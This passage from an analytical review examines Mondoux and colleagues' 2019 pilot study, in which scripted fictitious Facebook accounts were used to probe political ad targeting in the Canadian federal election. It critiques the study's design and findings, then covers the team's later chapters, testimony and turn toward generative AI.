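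The point about evidence is harder to answer. The 2016 article describes a circuit that appears to run smoothly from the first post to the final click, but the article includes no engineers, advertising buyers or users. Someone who spent a few months with an advertising team might find categories nobody trusts, predictions that fail, or staff who choose audiences by habit, much as the camera operators did.

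## Political messages on Facebook and later public work

Mondoux and three colleagues, Jonathan Bonneau, Grondin Robillard and Ménard, tried to observe part of Facebook's data circuit directly. Their university's ethics committee approved the project in January 2019, and they reported on it in *Fighting the "System"* (2022), a chapter in *New Perspectives in Critical Data Studies*, edited by Hepp, Jarke and Kramp. Bonneau is the chapter's first author and Mondoux its last. The four admit that platforms are so reluctant to give researchers access that critical scholars are tempted to give up on evidence and write theory instead.

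The researchers wanted to know how automation affects the way political messages are produced, delivered and received, and in particular which kinds of user receive which advertisements. They used the Canadian federal election of October 2019 as their test case. The chapter explicitly reports a pilot study, and most of its findings are about the method.

### What outsiders cannot see

"Opacity" in the chapter's subtitle refers to the parts of Facebook's selection process that nobody outside the company can inspect. When a party buys an advertisement, it can describe the audience it wants, upload a list of people, or leave the choice to Facebook. Facebook's software then selects which accounts will see the advertisement. Facebook offers users a short explanation of why an advertisement appeared, but the researchers found these explanations too broad or too cryptic, given how finely an advertiser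 can define an audience.

The team chose reverse engineering, working out how a system operates by watching what it does under known conditions. To do this with targeted advertising, an outsider must control either the messages or the people who receive them. The team could not control the parties' messages, so it created fictitious recipients.

The study used about 100 control accounts, which ran from 10 August to 10 December 2019, and had no human participants. The researchers considered using real volunteers but decided against it. They would have needed hundreds of people willing to give them access to their accounts and keep a careful diary for months, and people may change how they use Facebook when they know they are being studied. Real accounts also contain other people's personal data.

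### A hundred invented Montrealers

Each account had a random combination of common Quebec first and last names, a computer-generated face and a Hotmail address, because Hotmail was the only popular service that didn't ask for a mobile number. Facebook expects an account to be active in the region where someone creates it, so the researchers put all the accounts in Montreal.

They then gave each account a set of traits. Its age group was either 18–35 or 35–60. An "open" account had 100 friends, all of them other control accounts, and wrote long first-person posts with exclamation marks. A "closed" one had at most 40 friends and wrote short, neutral posts. Some accounts were active, and others were passive, with less than 30 minutes of activity a day. Some used mostly positive words and others mostly negative ones. Each account also liked pages on subjects such as food, sports or technology,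 and was randomly labelled with one of the five main parties or as neutral.

Scripts ran the accounts. A script logged in, typing the password at an irregular speed to look human, and scrolled through the news feed taking screenshots. It then published a post, scrolled through the feed again to catch any immediate change, and logged out. Finally, it cleared the trackers and the connection history.

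The idea is sound because if two accounts differ only in their political label and receive different advertisements, the label probably explains the difference. But age, the three behavioural traits and the six labels make 96 combinations even without interests, so 100 accounts provide about one for each. The team grouped the accounts into ten profile types, which is more workable but makes it harder to tell which trait matters.

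### The missing advertisements

Most of the accounts never received an advertisement from any of the five main parties, even on election day, so the project could not make its planned comparison between profiles. A few accounts did receive them, but the paper doesn't report how many, what those accounts saw, or how many messages the researchers captured in total.

They did learn what makes ordinary advertisements appear. An account with an empty browsing history received none. After a script had visited a few commercial sites that use cookies, such as Amazon and the shoe shop Aldo, advertisements appeared in the right-hand column of the desktop page, sometimes only after days or weeks. Once the account had clicked on some of these, advertisements also appeared in the main feed. The researchers conclude that the quickest way for an advertiser to reach a new account is to target people who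 have visited its website. Advertisers commonly do this with the Facebook pixel, a piece of code in a web page that lets Facebook match the visitor to an account.

The researchers report that neither time spent connected nor the number of likes, searches and games on Facebook affected whether an account received advertisements. They also found that passive accounts never received targeted advertisements whatever else they did, which led the team to delete them. These two findings are hard to reconcile. An account also apparently needed a friend that was more active than itself, and the researchers used their own account for this purpose. Some aspect of activity seems to matter, but the pilot doesn't identify which one.

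The authors offer four explanations for the missing political advertisements.

1. The parties may have aimed only at people they already had some contact with, such as members, visitors to their websites and people who had interacted with their Facebook pages. The authors find this surprising, since the Conservatives and the Liberals each spent close to a million Canadian dollars on Facebook advertising and presumably wanted new voters. It seems less surprising if a campaign's main aim is to get its supporters to vote or donate.
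2. The parties may not have targeted Montreal. The authors think this less likely but cannot rule it out, because they had no accounts anywhere else.
3. The parties may have let Facebook choose the audience, and Facebook may have passed over accounts with no clear political convictions.
4. Facebook may watch new accounts for some time before it includes them in targeting, probably to limit fake ones.

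The third explanation points to a weakness in the design. The ethics rules kept the accounts from joining political groups, and the parties' vocabularies overlapped so much that no post clearly belonged to one party. An account's political label mainly determined which political messages it would like, comment on or share. If a "Conservative" account received hardly any such messages, it had few chances to behave differently from a "Green" one, and Facebook may have had almost no way to tell them apart.

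The authors do not discuss a fifth possibility. Their scripts cleared the trackers after every session, and their own tests showed that accounts without a browsing history received no advertisements. If the scripts did this throughout the campaign, they kept removing the history that accounts needed to receive advertisements. A party's website could then have had trouble recognising a returning visitor, even if the party wanted to reach that person.

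### What this does to the earlier theory

The result about cookies is the most useful for Mondoux's wider argument, which it partly corrects. In the 2016 article on Big Data as a way of governing, the circuit began when a user posted something on Facebook. In the pilot, visits to online shops outside Facebook triggered advertising, but posts and likes on Facebook didn't. The authors conclude that Facebook can target people only with the traces they leave across a wider network of commercial partners. They reject the "hypodermic" model, an old idea in media research that a message works on its audience like an injection.

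This suggests that Facebook is less powerful on its own and that the surveillance is more widespread. Someone who posts nothing on Facebook but shops online may be easier to target than someone who posts every day but regularly deletes cookies.

The pilot gives much less support to the political conclusions at the end of the chapter. The authors write that it let them observe the "machinization of politics", in which technical means hide the values a policy is supposed to serve, and success becomes the only measure of a political goal. They connect this with hyperindividualism, arguing that people who reject ideology also lose the common standards it provided, and that automated systems replace those standards. They see the 2020 American election as an early sign of where this leads. These conclusions may be true, but a pilot of a hundred accounts that received almost no political advertising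 cannot establish them. Nor can it establish that recommendation algorithms shut people in echo chambers, a claim the authors take from other research and use to explain their own result.

Their practical position is easier to defend. They argue that any serious ethical or political audit of these systems requires making the algorithms visible, and that private ownership is an obstacle. They cite their own experience of having to play "hide-and-seek" with a company that was trying to delete their accounts as fakes. Enough of the fakes survived for them to also ask whether advertisers pay a fair price if automated accounts see their advertisements too.

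### Exposure and its effects

The screenshots record only whether an advertisement appeared on an account's screen. Real voters could have seen political advertisements on Facebook in 2019. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, found that Facebook was the main online platform for political advertising in that election, after Google had withdrawn from it for the campaign. Six in ten Canadian adults reported using Facebook's news feed, and 36 per cent checked it every day. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Digital Ecosystem Research Challenge Report* also describes extensive use of Facebook advertising by the parties. The parties were therefore active on Facebook, and the control accounts' empty feeds show only that their advertising did not reach a certain kind of new, artificial account.

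The Dais also concluded that Facebook had complied with Canada's law on political advertising, and that this had made such advertising more transparent. The complaint about opacity can still hold, because people can use a public register to see what a party published, but not why the platform showed it to some people and not others.

Even a complete record of who saw which advertisements would not reveal their effect on opinions or votes. A person may scroll past an advertisement without reading it, or read it and get annoyed. Control accounts cannot be used to measure the effect either, because they have no opinions and cannot vote. If the first explanation is right and the Liberals showed their advertisements mostly to people who had visited the Liberal website, those people would vote Liberal more often than others, but many of them would have done so anyway. To isolate the effect of the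 advertisements, a researcher would need to compare their votes with those of a similar group that did not see them, ideally with people assigned to the two groups at random.

The team planned a larger study, with about 1,500 accounts in Montreal and five other Quebec locations and matching accounts on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. They wanted to correlate profile types with the messages received, and to check those messages against the official register of political advertising. The larger study would have addressed the limitation to Montreal and the small numbers, but it would still have measured only exposure. They expected to run it during a federal campaign in autumn 2023, but Canada held no federal election between September 2021 and April 2025.

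By then Facebook had changed, which limits what can be learned about it from the 2019 data. Meta, its owner, had blocked news in Canada in a dispute over paying publishers. DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) cites an estimate that Canadians' views of news on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by about 11 million a day, and argues that hyper-partisan content filled the space. In January 2025 Meta also decided to end its fact-checking programmes. The pilot recorded news as one type of source, and a repeat would find a very different feed.

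### Public work and the 2023 chapter

Mondoux's co-authors gave the public testimony associated with this research. Grondin Robillard spoke to a House of Commons committee about foreign interference on behalf of GRISQ, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She argued that social media companies need content to circulate, whether or not it is true, and described nearly the same data circuit as the 2016 article. Bonneau appeared before Quebec's Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans et des réseaux sociaux chez les jeunes, which studied the effects of screens and social networks on young people. Their testimony cannot be treated as Mondoux's own, even where the ideas are close to his.

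GRISQ has since applied its older question about who controls the circulation of information to generative AI. Its call for papers, *Plateformes, IA générative et régulation algorithmique* (2025), announced a conference in Montreal on 8 and 9 May 2025 about the power that the large platforms and generative AI have over the news media. The conference was part of the annual congress of Acfas, a French-language association for the advancement of research.

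A collective book of uncertain date shows Mondoux's own move towards artificial intelligence. Ménard and Mondoux wrote the introduction, and the first part is about artificial intelligence. The contributors include Ouellet, Bonenfant and Rouvroy. The note on Mondoux describes him as a sociologist who specialises in how digital technologies bring about a form of governmentality linked to new ways of reproducing society. The 2012 note also put social reproduction first, but it referred to the *banalisation* of surveillance instead of governmentality.

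Mondoux's latest dated publication in CRICIS's list for Grondin Robillard is a second chapter on Facebook, "Automatisation des messages et publicités à caractère politique dans les médias socionumériques" (2023). He is the first author this time, with Ménard, Grondin Robillard and Bonneau as co-authors. The fifteen-page chapter appears in *Gouverner par les données ?*, a French collection of case studies edited by the political sociologist Anaïs Theviot. Theviot brought the contributors together to treat the algorithm as a political and social object, which people make under particular conditions and with particular aims. This approach fits the team's long-standing argument that technology is not neutral.

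The 2023 chapter probably draws on the same data as the 2022 one. Both have the same four authors and are about Facebook, and the 2023 title is close to the pilot's stated objective. The data cannot come from the large study planned for autumn 2023, because the book came out that June. They could instead come from the September 2021 election. Because the data probably overlap, the two chapters should not count as independent evidence about how Facebook distributes political messages.
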